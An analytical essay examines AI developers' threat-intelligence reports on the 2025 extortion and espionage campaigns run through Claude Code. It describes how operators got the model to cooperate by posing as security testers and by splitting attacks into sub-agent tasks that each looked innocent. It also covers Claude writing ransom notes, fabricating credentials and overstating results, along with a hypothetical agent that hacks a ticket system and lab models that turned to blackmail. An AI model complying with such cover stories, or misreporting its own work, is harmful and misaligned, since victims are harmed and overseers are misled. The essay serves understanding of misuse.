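# Agentic misuse cases in AI developers' threat-intelligence reports

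## What developers disclose, and how misuse is told apart from accident

A threat-intelligence report is an AI developer's published account of people it caught using its models for harm, and of how it responded. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since it began publishing such accounts in February 2024. Early cases mostly involved people who asked a model for advice, text or code and then did the harm themselves. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed two cases of agentic misuse, in which its Claude models carried out much of the attack: an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, and an espionage campaign that Anthropic attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Reports from 2026 describe more agentic misuse, and also intrusions that AI agents carried out during tests without direction from an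 attacker.

Those last intrusions do not fit easily into the distinction between misuse and accident, which is where much thinking about AI risk starts. Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to cause. An accident is harm from an AI system that neither its developer nor its operator (the person or group that runs the system and gives it its goals) intended. Classifying a case requires knowing what the system did and what the people around it wanted, and much of the evidence on both comes from the developers.

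### What goes into a threat-intelligence report

Anthropic's reports come from its Threat Intelligence team, which investigates real cases and is part of the company's Safeguards organisation. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published that August, describes its main case phase by phase and notes what the model contributed. A typical case study in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) has fixed headings for the actor, the actor's behaviour, the "completions" (what the model produced) and the impact. Cases at both companies end in much the same way, with the developer banning the accounts, passing technical traces to partners or authorities, and often improving its classifiers, the automated screens that flag or block harmful requests or patterns of activity. Anthropic also gives the groups it catches a GTG number, short for "generative threat group". The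 extortionist of 2025 is GTG-2002 and the espionage group is GTG-1002.

Developers learn of misuse in several ways. According to Anthropic's August 2025 report, its investigators found one espionage group through ad hoc searches and a malware developer through Clio, a privacy-preserving tool for analysing how people use Claude. Public reporting and private tips from other companies led them to a ring of fraudulent job applicants. Automated checks caught a North Korean group before its accounts had sent any prompts.

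Google's equivalent is a series that its Threat Intelligence Group has published every few months since late 2025. Microsoft also has a threat-intelligence team. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) cites a July 2026 Microsoft report on a method of data theft and malware delivery that one of Anthropic's GTG groups had used, so two companies sometimes describe parts of the same activity.

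Developers choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found, so readers can't work out from these reports how common agentic misuse is. The publishers also have a commercial interest. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) pairs its warning about a shift to autonomous attacks with an advertisement for a defensive product built on Gemini, Google's own model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) ends by arguing that the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers also make it crucial for defence. That may well be true, and the commercial interest doesn't make the accounts false. But it is a reason to check, for each claim, what the developer could observe, which depends on how the agents work.

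### How a coding agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. A coding agent is a language model connected to a computer's command line and files, so some of its text runs as commands. Both 2025 campaigns used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Suppose a volunteer who looks after a choir's website opens a coding agent in the site's folder and asks it to fix some broken links. The software sends her request to the model, along with a description of the available tools. The model replies with a command that lists the files, and the software runs it and sends back the list. The model's next command tests every link on every page and finds six failures. Further commands open one of the faulty pages, correct a misspelled address, and test all the links again. This loop of goal, command, result and next command continues until the test finds no broken links or the model replies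 with a question for her. She chose the goal but none of the commands, which she may not know how to read.

She can also avoid repeating her preferences by putting them in a standing instruction file, a page of plain text that the software gives the model as background. She can use it to ask for British spelling and no changes to the members' page, and to note that the site belongs to the choir. The model has little means of checking who owns the site.

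Tool connections let the agent work outside the folder. Some use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting outside programs to a model, and could let the agent operate a web browser or look up concert dates in a shared calendar. On a large site, a lead agent can divide the pages among sub-agents, which are further runs of the model. Each sub-agent goes through the same loop on its share of the work and reports back. It can check ten pages without information about what the other pages are for. The volunteer can also set an approval point, where the work stops until she gives permission, for example before anything goes live. The software around the model that gives it tools and memory, splits up its tasks and chains them together is called its scaffolding.

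Attackers use the same parts. Anthropic's 2026 report describes criminals who set a general goal and leave the agent to examine the environment, write and run scripts, summarise the results and repeat until the task is complete. Anthropic adds that very often the operator may not directly understand the systems under attack, much as the choir volunteer may not understand her own website.

### What a developer can and cannot see

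When a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can examine its inputs and outputs. With a chatbot these are questions and answers, but with a coding agent they also include the commands the model issues and the results that come back. Anthropic could therefore estimate how much of the espionage campaign the model had carried out by itself. It based this estimate on the pace and volume of requests, and on the mismatch between the large amounts of data going in and the small amounts of text coming out. This is decent evidence, and better than a chatbot's log could supply, but it is still an inference from traffic, since Anthropic did not observe what the operators were doing between their messages.

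A developer can see only the parts of a victim's network that the agent's commands reach, unless the victim or an investigator supplies more information. The agent's own summaries are unreliable. In the espionage campaign, Claude at times claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work. Operators' boasts are unreliable too. OpenAI found a romance-scam network in Cambodia whose messages suggested that it was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. Both figures came mainly from the scammers' own inputs, and OpenAI could not verify them.

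Developers also cannot see how people use other companies' models. OpenAI noted in October 2025 that it was increasingly catching people who appeared to use several models for one project. After a refusal, a user may continue the work where the developer cannot see it. In one 2026 case, OpenAI's model declined to help plan an influence operation, and the same user later asked it to edit status reports which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without the model's help. Anthropic acknowledges in its espionage report that "we only have visibility into Claude usage", but judges that the case likely reflects how people are misusing frontier models in general. That judgement may be right, but Anthropic cannot establish it from Claude's logs.

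Google has a wider view than most developers because Mandiant, its incident-response business, investigates break-ins from the victim's side. The May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* combines Mandiant's findings with what the company sees on Gemini. Google also tries to detect the use of models it does not run. In one criminal group's script, it found an attack on a zero-day, a flaw still unknown to the software's maker. It had high confidence that the group had used an AI model to find and exploit the flaw, though it did not think the model was Gemini. The clues were textbook formatting, a large number of explanatory notes, and a severity score that the model seemed to have made up. Such clues can suggest that a model wrote some of the code, but they do not show how much of the planning a person did.

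Even the operator's identity can be uncertain. Some attackers in Anthropic's 2026 report used stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a model at the key owner's expense, so their activity appears under the owner's name.

The operator's intent is the hardest thing for a developer to establish, because it reaches the developer through the operator's own messages, and an operator who needs the model's cooperation has good reason to lie. In both 2025 campaigns, the operators used much the same cover story, falsely claiming that the task was security testing. An investigator who later reviews weeks of activity together can recognize the lie, but a sub-agent given a single task has far less evidence. The espionage group's scaffolding split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation.

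### Accident, misuse and structure

AI risks are usually divided into misuse and accident, largely according to intention. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) called this the prevailing approach in the field, and wrote *Thinking About Risks From AI* because they found it too narrow. They describe misuse risks as those in which people use AI unethically, most clearly when the motive is malicious, as when someone uses a deepfake (a realistic but synthetic image or recording) for political disruption. Accident risks involve harm from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misidentifies what is around it and crashes.

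Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that the categories of misuse and accident both focus on the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Each category also implies a remedy aimed at one agent, such as changing the malicious person's motives or access, or making the engineer more careful. They added a third perspective, structural risk, for harm that arises from incentives and the wider environment, where changing one agent's behaviour would do little to reduce the danger. They cite the view that Europe's railways helped cause the First World War because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as intended, and nobody misused them.

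What looks like a simple accident can also have structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed a person in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

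Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, redrew the map six years later. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, name four areas of risk and give each a key driver. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks.)

| Risk area | What happens | Key driver |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary |
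| Misalignment | The system takes actions that it knows the developer did not intend | The AI is an adversary |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without realising it | The real world is complex |
| Structural risks | Several people, organisations or systems interact harmfully, with no single one at fault | Incentives, culture and the like |

Shah and colleagues group together risks that call for similar defences, and keeping a hostile person away from a capability takes different defences from guarding against a hostile system. They use "knows" in the second row very broadly, to include a bias that training instilled in the model as well as deliberate deceit. The older notion of an accident covers both misalignment and mistakes, so misalignment is one possible cause of an accident.

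*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks into the ticketing system to get seats that other people already hold. It classifies this as misalignment because the customer didn't intend the hack.

### Who wanted the harm, and who carried it out

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote, it was fairly easy to tell misuse from accident, because in the standard examples of misuse a person acted and the system was a tool. Someone who spreads a deepfake to disrupt an election wants the harm and causes it, while in the self-driving car example nobody wants the crash and the machine causes it. The terms "misuse" and "accident" each cover both who wanted the harm and who or what carried it out. There was little need to separate these two questions as long as people carried out the intended harm and machines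 caused the unintended harm.

Agents can separate the intent to cause harm from the actions that cause it. In the 2025 campaigns, people wanted the harm, but a model carried out many of the steps, including some that the operators had not spelled out. Google has described this as a change from "a passive advisor" to "an active participant in the offensive chain". DeepMind's definition of misuse, which refers to a user who instructs a system to take harmful actions, can cover these cases, but it doesn't specify how much of the harm the instruction must contain. An operator who asks for money and leaves the agent to pick the victims' most painful secrets has intended extortion, but perhaps not everything the agent did to achieve it.

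In the cinema ticket example, even a complete record of every command would not show a developer whether the break-in was misuse or an accident. Suppose an honest customer asks for two good seats at a sold-out showing and the agent breaks into the ticketing system. Now suppose a thief types the same request, hoping, without saying so, that the agent will break in. The commands and the damage are the same in both cases. By the definitions above, the first is an accident and the second is misuse, only because the thief wanted the break-in.

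Much turns on the answer, because the remedies differ. A ban on the account deals with the thief and does nothing about an agent that breaks into ticketing systems for honest customers. Better training might stop both break-ins. Shah and colleagues warn that their four areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and expect many real scenarios to mix them, so a case that needs two labels does not by itself refute the scheme. Whether the labels still do useful work depends on the cases, which developers disclosed in roughly this order:

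- August 2025: Anthropic reports the extortion campaign.
- November 2025: Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes malware that uses AI to alter its behaviour as it runs. Eight days later Anthropic makes the espionage campaign public.
- February 2026: OpenAI reports on scams and influence operations that used its models, mostly for writing, translation and planning.
- May 2026: Google reports the zero-day attack that it believes criminals developed with AI.
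- September 2026: Anthropic publishes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. A new edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) follows; human attackers remain involved, as Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026) notes in its summary, and many of the techniques are still on trial.
- November 2026: the next edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) carries the subtitle "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

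## The extortion campaign run with Claude Code in 2025

In mid-2025 the operator GTG-2002 used Claude Code to break into organisations, copy their private records and demand money not to publish them. Anthropic counted at least 17 targeted organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The operator left the files readable instead of encrypting them until the victim paid, as traditional ransomware does. Good backups can help an organisation recover from encryption, but they don't prevent publication. The demands usually ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and were occasionally higher.

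Accounts differ on whether all 17 organisations were affected. Anthropic wrote in its August 2025 report that the campaign "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations, and in its shorter web summary that the operator "targeted" them. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the scheme had "impacted" them. Anthropic describes Claude extracting data from at least four victims, including a defence contractor, a financial institution and more than one healthcare provider. Their records included Social Security numbers, bank details, patient information and defence documents under US export controls. It is unclear how many of the others lost data.

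Anthropic called this use of a coding agent to carry out operations inside victims' networks "vibe hacking", a term it credits to security researchers. The Star's *'Vibe hacking' puts chatbots to work for cybercriminals* (2025) explains the name as a twist on "vibe coding", in which people with little expertise have an AI tool write software for them.

Anthropic describes the operator as a sophisticated cybercriminal who supplied the agent with detailed methods of attack, although the term "vibe hacking" suggests an amateur. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, similarly says in *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat* (Field, 2025) that a sophisticated individual could now do what might once have taken a team of such people. Klein's claim is about saving labour. Anthropic also expects such attacks to spread because AI reduces the expertise they require. It may be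 right, but a skilled operator's campaign is weak evidence for that prediction.

### The date of the campaign

Anthropic published the case on 27 August 2025 and said the attacks on the 17 organisations had happened "in just the last month", which, taken literally, means late July and August. The Hacker News (2025) dated the operation to July without saying why. In November, Anthropic wrote that it had made its "vibe hacking" findings in June.

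These dates can't all be right. Anthropic says it banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation, so if it discovered the operation in June, a month of attacks in July or August is unlikely. Most likely, "the last month" meant the month before investigators wrote up the case, and nobody updated the phrase before publication. The Hacker News may have counted back from August.

June is the best date for the discovery because it is the only month Anthropic has named. The attacks probably took place in the weeks before. This is roughly consistent with a talk Klein gave in April 2026. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he described a first, fairly crude ransomware case in the spring of 2025 and said the extortion campaign was discovered two months later. Gizmodo's *Chatbot’s Crime Spree Used AI to Grab Bank Details, Social Security Numbers* differs from these accounts in reporting that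 the operation lasted more than three months. That could be true if it includes preparation, but Anthropic's account contains no such figure.

### Who decided what in the five phases

Anthropic divides the campaign into five phases and describes the AI's role in each, but does not do the same for the operator. Readers have to infer the operator's decisions from the instruction file, requests that Anthropic paraphrases, and a remark or two in later documents.

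To find victims, Claude first scanned thousands of remote-access points, the gateways through which staff log in from outside, and wrote programs that sorted the results by country and type of technology. Anthropic calls the targeting opportunistic, which suggests that the operator had no fixed list of victims and went where the scans found weaknesses. But the instruction file included the operator's scheme for ranking targets, so Claude was finding organisations that met the operator's criteria. The operator may also have supplied the access in at least some cases, since Anthropic's November report mentions intrusions that started from already compromised remote-access connections.

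In the second phase, Claude worked inside the networks. It mapped them, identified the most important machines and collected login details. During intrusions, it also advised on gaining higher privileges and reaching more machines. The operator's file gave a general method, from initial reconnaissance to maintaining access, but Claude had to work out how to apply it to each network. Anthropic stresses that the file was "simply a preferential guide" and lists how best to penetrate a network among the decisions Claude made.

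Few of the people Anthropic catches use a model this way. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used its models to develop malware and other attack capabilities, but only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used them to move from machine to machine within a victim's network. Using a coding agent was not unusual, since 80% of the people in the study misused Claude Code. Guru and colleagues selected accounts with enough recorded detail to classify, so the percentages may not hold for all misuse. Still, 6.5% is low enough that it is fairly safe to call GTG-2002 an exception.

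In the third phase, Claude wrote malicious programs and disguised them to evade security software. The operator asked for the disguise, but Claude chose the technical means and produced alternatives when early versions failed. Anthropic doesn't say whether the operator reported those failures or Claude found them by running the programs and reading the results. If Claude found them, the operator could have written as little as one sentence in this phase.

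Claude then stole data from several organisations. It went through the data, pulled out thousands of individual records and organised the material for sale or blackmail. Anthropic says Claude also decided which data to take. The operator's requests appear to have been broad. An illustrative summary in the August report includes requests to locate financial systems and obtain citizens' records, which would leave much of the selection to Claude.

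In the last phase, Claude used the stolen data to prepare ransom demands. It analysed each victim's finances to work out a suitable ransom, then wrote a note that cited exact financial figures, the number of employees and the regulations of the victim's industry. The notes appeared on the victims' machines and set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, with penalties that grew over time. Claude also drew up what Anthropic calls "profit plans" for making money from a victim by blackmailing the organisation, selling its data to other criminals, or extorting the individuals whose details were in the files.

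The operator presumably chose between the options, since there would otherwise be little reason to list them, but Anthropic doesn't say so outright. It also doesn't say who approved the final sums or who dealt with any victims that wrote back.

### Strategic decisions with a human in the loop

In August, Anthropic wrote that Claude had made "both tactical and strategic decisions". In November, it wrote of the same findings that humans had "remained very much in the loop directing operations", which at first sight seems to be a change of position.

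A person can direct work closely and still leave most of the thinking to someone else. The choir volunteer in the previous section could spend all afternoon reading each result from her agent and typing the next request, while the agent decided which pages to repair first and how. According to Anthropic's web summary, Claude "was allowed to make" its decisions in the extortion campaign. The operator had delegated them and could presumably have taken them back at any point.

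An operator can be in the loop without approving each step. According to the illustrative material in the August report, the operator had switched off the agent's confirmations, wanted immediate execution, and told it to move to the next victim after finishing with one. If that is accurate, there were few approval points, perhaps none. The operator directed the campaign by giving orders and reading results.

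Anthropic's examples of "strategic" decisions are how to penetrate a network, which data to take and how to frame a demand. Many people would call most of these tactical, since they concern how to carry out an extortion. The profit plans come closest to strategy because they compare different ways of making money from a victim, but the operator set the aim of making money from stolen data. In the laboratory experiments covered in a later section, by contrast, models resorted to blackmail that nobody had requested.

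Anthropic also compared the campaign with different cases in the two descriptions. In August it compared the campaign with earlier misuse, in which a model mostly gave advice, so Claude's part looked very large. Klein told Field that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In November the comparison was with the espionage campaign, where people intervened much less often, so the extortionist looked hands-on. Anthropic was announcing a new development each time, and each description makes the newly reported case look like the break with the past.

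Anthropic did not publish an estimate of the model's share of the work for GTG-2002, though it did for the espionage campaign. It also did not report how many messages the operator sent or how much time passed between them. Without these figures, either statement could describe an operator who typed an instruction every few minutes or one who checked in a few times a day.

### What Claude could tell about the purpose

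The operator claimed in the instruction file that the work was security testing covered by official support contracts. Companies do hire people to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Like criminals, these authorised testers look for weak entry points, collect passwords, and check whether security software notices a disguised program. The tasks in the first three phases were therefore broadly consistent with the cover story.

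The fourth phase is harder to reconcile with security testing. A tester needs at most a handful of patient records to prove that they can be accessed, but Claude extracted thousands and organised them so that the attacker could make money from them.

By the fifth phase, the cover story explains almost nothing. A company doesn't hire a security tester to work out the largest ransom it could afford, or to plan the blackmail of the people in its files. The plan to sell the data to other criminals doesn't fit even the best innocent explanation, which is that this was a mock attack of the kind companies sometimes stage to see how their managers cope. Such an exercise might well need a mock ransom note, but not a plan to sell the data.

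Claude may have helped with the extortion campaign because the operator deceived it about the situation. Or the deception may have hardly mattered by the end, and Claude's training to refuse harmful requests failed even though the harm was obvious.

The main evidence for deception is that the operator wrote a cover story, which would have been unnecessary if Claude would help anyone who asked for an extortion campaign. Anthropic also says that in the later espionage campaign, false claims to be working for legitimate security firms were the key to getting Claude to take part. Such a claim might remain effective because an agent that has spent days on a supposed security test receives each new request as the next step of that test, and the step from sorting a company's financial records to estimating what it could pay may look small.

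However, the way the operator delivered the cover story counts against this reading. Anthropic says that the instruction file provided "persistent context for every interaction". If so, Claude had both the claim of authorised testing and the request for a ransom note in its context when it wrote the notes, and could have found the contradiction without looking anything up. Anthropic doesn't describe any scaffolding here like the espionage group's, which hid the wider purpose from the sub-agents. The instruction file also included a ranking of targets alongside its claim of authorised testing.

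The August report mentions the cover story in half a sentence before describing the methods of attack, and it does not say that the story fooled Claude. According to The Standard's *Vibe hacking puts chatbots to work for cybercriminals*, Anthropic acknowledged that its safety measures had been unable to prevent the misuse, which is true whether or not Claude was fooled.

Deception is a reasonable explanation for Claude's compliance in the early phases, but a poor one for the last. Whether a network scan is harmful depends on who authorised it, and a model can be wrong about that even if its training was sound. A ransom note that sets a deadline and threatens to expose medical records is harmful whoever authorised it. The cover story may have made Claude more willing to write one, but if so, its training failed against a very weak excuse.

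If the operator deceived Claude, a developer might look for ways to verify that a security tester really has permission. If the refusal training failed, verification would not help, and the developer would need a model or a classifier that reacts to the ransom note itself. The case is misuse either way, because the operator wanted the extortion. But Anthropic did not intend Claude to write ransom notes, and if Claude wrote them after it had been given the facts, the case also starts to resemble misalignment in Google DeepMind's sense.

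### What the published examples can settle

The August report contains many examples that seem to settle the question. One summarizes the operator's intentions, which include turning access into money through digital currencies or the black market. Another describes the main task as a "security assessment" of a government financial institution and, directly below, gives the ultimate goal as demonstrating a complete compromise for extortion. In the sample ransom note, the extortionist offers the victim a security assessment in return for payment. If Claude wrote these documents, its own output included the criminal purpose alongside the cover story.

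The profit plan and ransom note in Anthropic's report are simulations. The report labels them as such, although one caption confusingly refers to a simulated ransom note "generated by Claude". Anthropic's web summary states more clearly that the company's threat-intelligence team created both documents for research and demonstration, and wrote the note after analysing files from the real operation.

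The simulations are therefore decent evidence of what kinds of document existed, but poor evidence of their wording. The word "extortion" in the summary may have come from the operator, from Claude, or from an investigator paraphrasing both. The examples can't show whether Claude hesitated, or whether the ransom notes were written in the same sessions as the break-ins. One example includes a bracketed remark that the operator had bypassed unspecified safety measures. This could mean that the operator deliberately attacked Claude's training, which would be a third explanation for its cooperation, or only that the operator had changed some settings.

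The mismatch between the cover story and the ransom notes is clear even without the simulations, because Anthropic also states in its own words that Claude set the ransom amounts, wrote the notes and drew up the profit plans. Learning why Claude did so would require the real session logs, especially any requests it refused. Anthropic's account mentions no refusals, though it would be surprising if there were none, given the subject. Even one case in which Claude refused to write a ransom note and then complied on a second attempt would be much more informative than the simulations.

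### The response, and what remains unknown

Anthropic's investigators seem to have found the campaign through ad hoc searches. The company's August report mentions in passing that they uncovered "the first case" this way, presumably meaning the extortion campaign, which opens the report. The report does not credit an automated alarm with the discovery.

Anthropic then banned the accounts and added a new detection method. According to the full report, it also began developing a classifier tailored to this kind of activity, but the web summary describes the classifier as already developed, so it may not have been in use when the news came out. Anthropic shared technical traces of the attack with partners and authorities. Klein confirmed to Field that, for every case in the report, the company had passed information to the appropriate government agencies, such as law enforcement or intelligence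 services.

By June 2026, according to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic's most capable models had safeguards that blocked individual requests for prohibited activity, such as ransomware development and mass data theft. The block on data theft matters more for a campaign like this one, because the operator never encrypted anything.

Nobody has published what the operator earned. Gizmodo calls the scheme the most profitable AI-assisted cybercrime to date and attributes this to Anthropic's report, but adds that it remains unclear how much the hacker extorted or how many firms paid. Anthropic actually claimed that the operator had used AI to an unprecedented degree, which is not a claim about profit. A ransom demand of $500,000 does not show what victims paid, and the operator may have earned anything from nothing to several million dollars.

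The operator's identity is almost as obscure. Field's article refers at one point to a "cybercrime ring" but also quotes Klein on what a single individual can now do. Gizmodo reports his view that the campaign appeared to come from one hacker outside the United States. SiliconANGLE's account of Klein's 2026 talk describes the operator as a Russian cybercriminal. That fits the simulated instruction file, which specifies communication in Russian, though many people outside Russia speak the language. Anthropic may have better evidence that it has not made public.

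Anthropic declined to identify the victims. None of these accounts names a suspect, reports an arrest or quotes anyone from an affected organisation. The press coverage adds interviews with Klein but no independent evidence about the break-ins.

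## The state-linked espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected another operation in which a group, GTG-1002, used Claude Code. The group wanted information rather than money. It targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions". Over the next ten days the company mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It published the case on 13 November.

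An automated alarm prompted this investigation, whereas investigators seem to have found the extortion campaign by searching. The investigation began within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, according to Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities. His December 2025 testimony to Congress, transcribed in the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), adds several details to Anthropic's November account.

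Anthropic has not given a more exact number of victims than "a handful". SC Media's estimate of a roughly 10 to 17% success rate assumes that this means three to five. Other coverage went further beyond what Anthropic had claimed. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opened by saying that Anthropic had reported breaches at 30 or more organisations, and heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* said that Anthropic had ultimately prevented the attack.

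### How the operators divided the work

GTG-1002 first built software that connected Claude Code to a web browser and to ordinary security-testing programs, most of them open source. An operator entered a target and, as Jacob Klein of Anthropic told CyberScoop, clicked a button. The software then tracked each attack's progress, moved it from phase to phase, and carried results over between sessions.

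Claude broke each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and sub-agents, also running Claude, carried them out. Each task could pass for ordinary security testing, and a sub-agent asked to scan one network had no information about the rest of the 30 victims. Graham testified that the group also spread the work over many accounts, using separate runs of the model for parts of the attacks on different targets.

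After people chose a target, Claude mapped its systems, looked for weaknesses, and wrote and tested code to exploit them. Once inside, it collected usernames and passwords, worked out which systems they opened, and used them to reach more machines. It then searched databases, picked out confidential business information and sorted it by value. It kept written records throughout so one operator could take over from another or resume after a break. Anthropic found signs that the group later handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

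The human operators made their decisions at approval points. Claude needed their permission to go from reconnaissance to a break-in, and again to use stolen credentials to move deeper into a network. The operators also made the final choice of which data to take and keep. In its web summary, Anthropic estimated "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" for each hacking campaign. The attack paused at these points. Klein said that after Claude had sent back a list of what it had found on a target, it did not start looking for ways in until a person had reviewed the list.

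The human operators clearly intended the harm, because they picked each victim and gave approval before the attack escalated. The extortionist in the previous section may have approved very little once the agent was running. How much the operators knew is less clear, because they relied on summaries that Claude had written. But someone who approves a break-in after reading a short summary still intends it, even with only a vague idea of how it will work.

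### What the 80 to 90 percent measures

The best-known claim about the case is that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, but Anthropic has worded it in several ways. In the full report, Anthropic says that Claude independently did 80 to 90% of "tactical" work, meaning carrying out the attack rather than choosing targets and giving approvals, and that people contributed 10 to 20% of "total effort". In its web summary, it applies the 80 to 90% figure to the campaign. Graham told Congress that the group had automated 80 to 90% of the work that previously required humans, and in his written statement he applied the figure to the campaign's tasks.

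The hours people spent building the scaffolding count toward the campaign and the total effort, but not toward the tactical work.

Anthropic hasn't published its calculation. It did publish two worked examples that set Claude's time beside the operator's. In the first, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and using it to break in, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes. Claude's share of the time is its own time divided by the total for both:

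| Combination | Breaking in | Extracting a database |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest agent time, longest human time | 60 of 70 minutes: 86% | 120 of 140 minutes: 86% |
| Shortest time for both | 60 of 62 minutes: 97% | 120 of 125 minutes: 96% |
| Longest time for both | 240 of 250 minutes: 96% | 360 of 380 minutes: 95% |
| Longest agent time, shortest human time | 240 of 242 minutes: 99% | 360 of 365 minutes: 99% |

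Measured by time, Claude's share of the work in the examples ranges from 86% to 99%, so only the low end falls between 80 and 90%. If the 80 to 90% estimate was meant as a share of time, either the examples involve unusually little human work or the estimate includes human work that they omit.

Time is a poor measure of autonomy because a slower model that did the same work under the same supervision would score higher. The examples also exclude the work of building the scaffolding, which Klein told CyberScoop was the hardest part of the whole system and "human intensive". Counting that work could greatly reduce Claude's share. Anthropic has published no totals, so the hours in this illustration are invented. If Claude ran for 100 hours and the operators supervised it for about four, in line with the middle rows of the table, Claude's share would be 96%. If the group also spent 80 hours building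 the scaffolding, that share would fall to 54%.

Effort could instead mean the human labour that the model replaced. Klein thought the same work would have taken a team of about ten. Graham's preliminary estimate was that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator, which would make its share ten out of 11, or 91%. Such estimates depend on what the imaginary team would have done by hand. Professional attackers already use programs that scan networks automatically, as Claude did. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), wrote that outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done anyway.

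Anthropic's figure best fits the published material if it is a share of tasks. The break-in example lists 14 steps for Claude and two for the operator, which gives Claude 88%. The database example lists nine and two, which gives 82%. Graham's written statement also fits this reading, because it describes the remaining 10 to 20% as tasks where people reviewed Claude's output and directed the models. The match may still be a coincidence, as Anthropic doesn't say that it counted this way, and dividing the work more finely can raise or lower the percentage.

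If every choice of command counts as a decision, Claude made nearly all the decisions in the attack. But the operators chose the targets and made the decisions that the attack had to wait for. Graham said that the attack "still fundamentally required a human operator" at several points. Klein called the operation the most autonomous misuse Anthropic had seen, but also "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

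Anthropic's claim that Claude executed most of the attack is therefore fairly well supported. The 80 to 90% figure is not evidence that Claude ran the campaign, though some people took it that way. At the hearing, Representative Josh Brecheen said the case showed that complex attacks could now proceed with "little to no human interaction". Republicans on his committee, House Homeland Security, had been more careful three weeks earlier, calling the campaign "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025).

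### Fabricated results

Anthropic says that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made data up. For example, it claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. Graham added that it sometimes reported success when it had failed. The operators had to check its claims carefully, which slowed them down. Anthropic regards this unreliability as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

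These errors hurt the attacker, but they were not a form of refusal. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claude was sabotaging the work, and CyberScoop describes the same flaw as common to all AI-generated research. Programmers run into much the same problem when a coding agent claims to have fixed a bug that is still there. This protection will probably shrink as models improve, because training that makes progress reports more accurate for programmers would also make them more accurate for spies.

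The fabrications also cast doubt on the time figures. Anthropic says that all claimed results needed careful validation, yet in its break-in example the operator spends at most ten minutes on up to four hours of Claude's work. That might be enough time to try a password, but it is hardly enough to establish whether a supposed secret is already public or whether a long technical report is true. Perhaps the operators only glanced at the results, or perhaps they checked them later and Anthropic's examples omit that time. If they checked later, humans did a larger share of the work than the examples imply.

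An hour that Claude spent pursuing credentials that never worked would still count as an hour of autonomous operation. A measure of useful work would exclude it, and might also exclude the hours spent attacking the 25 or so organisations with no confirmed break-in. That would be rather harsh, since human attackers often fail too. But Anthropic has published figures only for Claude's share of the labour, which could be high even if its share of the success was low.

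### Whether Claude lacked the wider context

Anthropic says Claude cooperated because the operators gave it pieces of the attack "without access to the broader malicious context" and used much the same cover story as the extortionist. Graham told Congress that the operators had deceived the model in this way "in some instances", so they may not always have needed to.

For most of the early work, the explanation is as convincing as it was in the extortion campaign. Here the targets were also kept separate, so a run of the model that worked on only one had no information about the others. A human employee asked to test a bank, a chemical manufacturer and several government agencies in the same fortnight might wonder how one small team had acquired so many clients.

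The database example is harder to explain as innocent. Claude logged in with stolen credentials, extracted scrambled passwords and other account details, and created a hidden account that would let the attackers return. It then downloaded the results, sorted them by intelligence value and wrote a summary. The best innocent explanation is again a staged attack, in which testers may well create a hidden account to see whether anyone notices. But testers have much less reason to download everything, and almost none to sort it by intelligence value, because the client already knows which of its secrets matter.

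However, the phrase "intelligence value" may be Anthropic's own. Anthropic has not published the operators' requests, which could have been worded more blandly, such as asking to put the most important records first.

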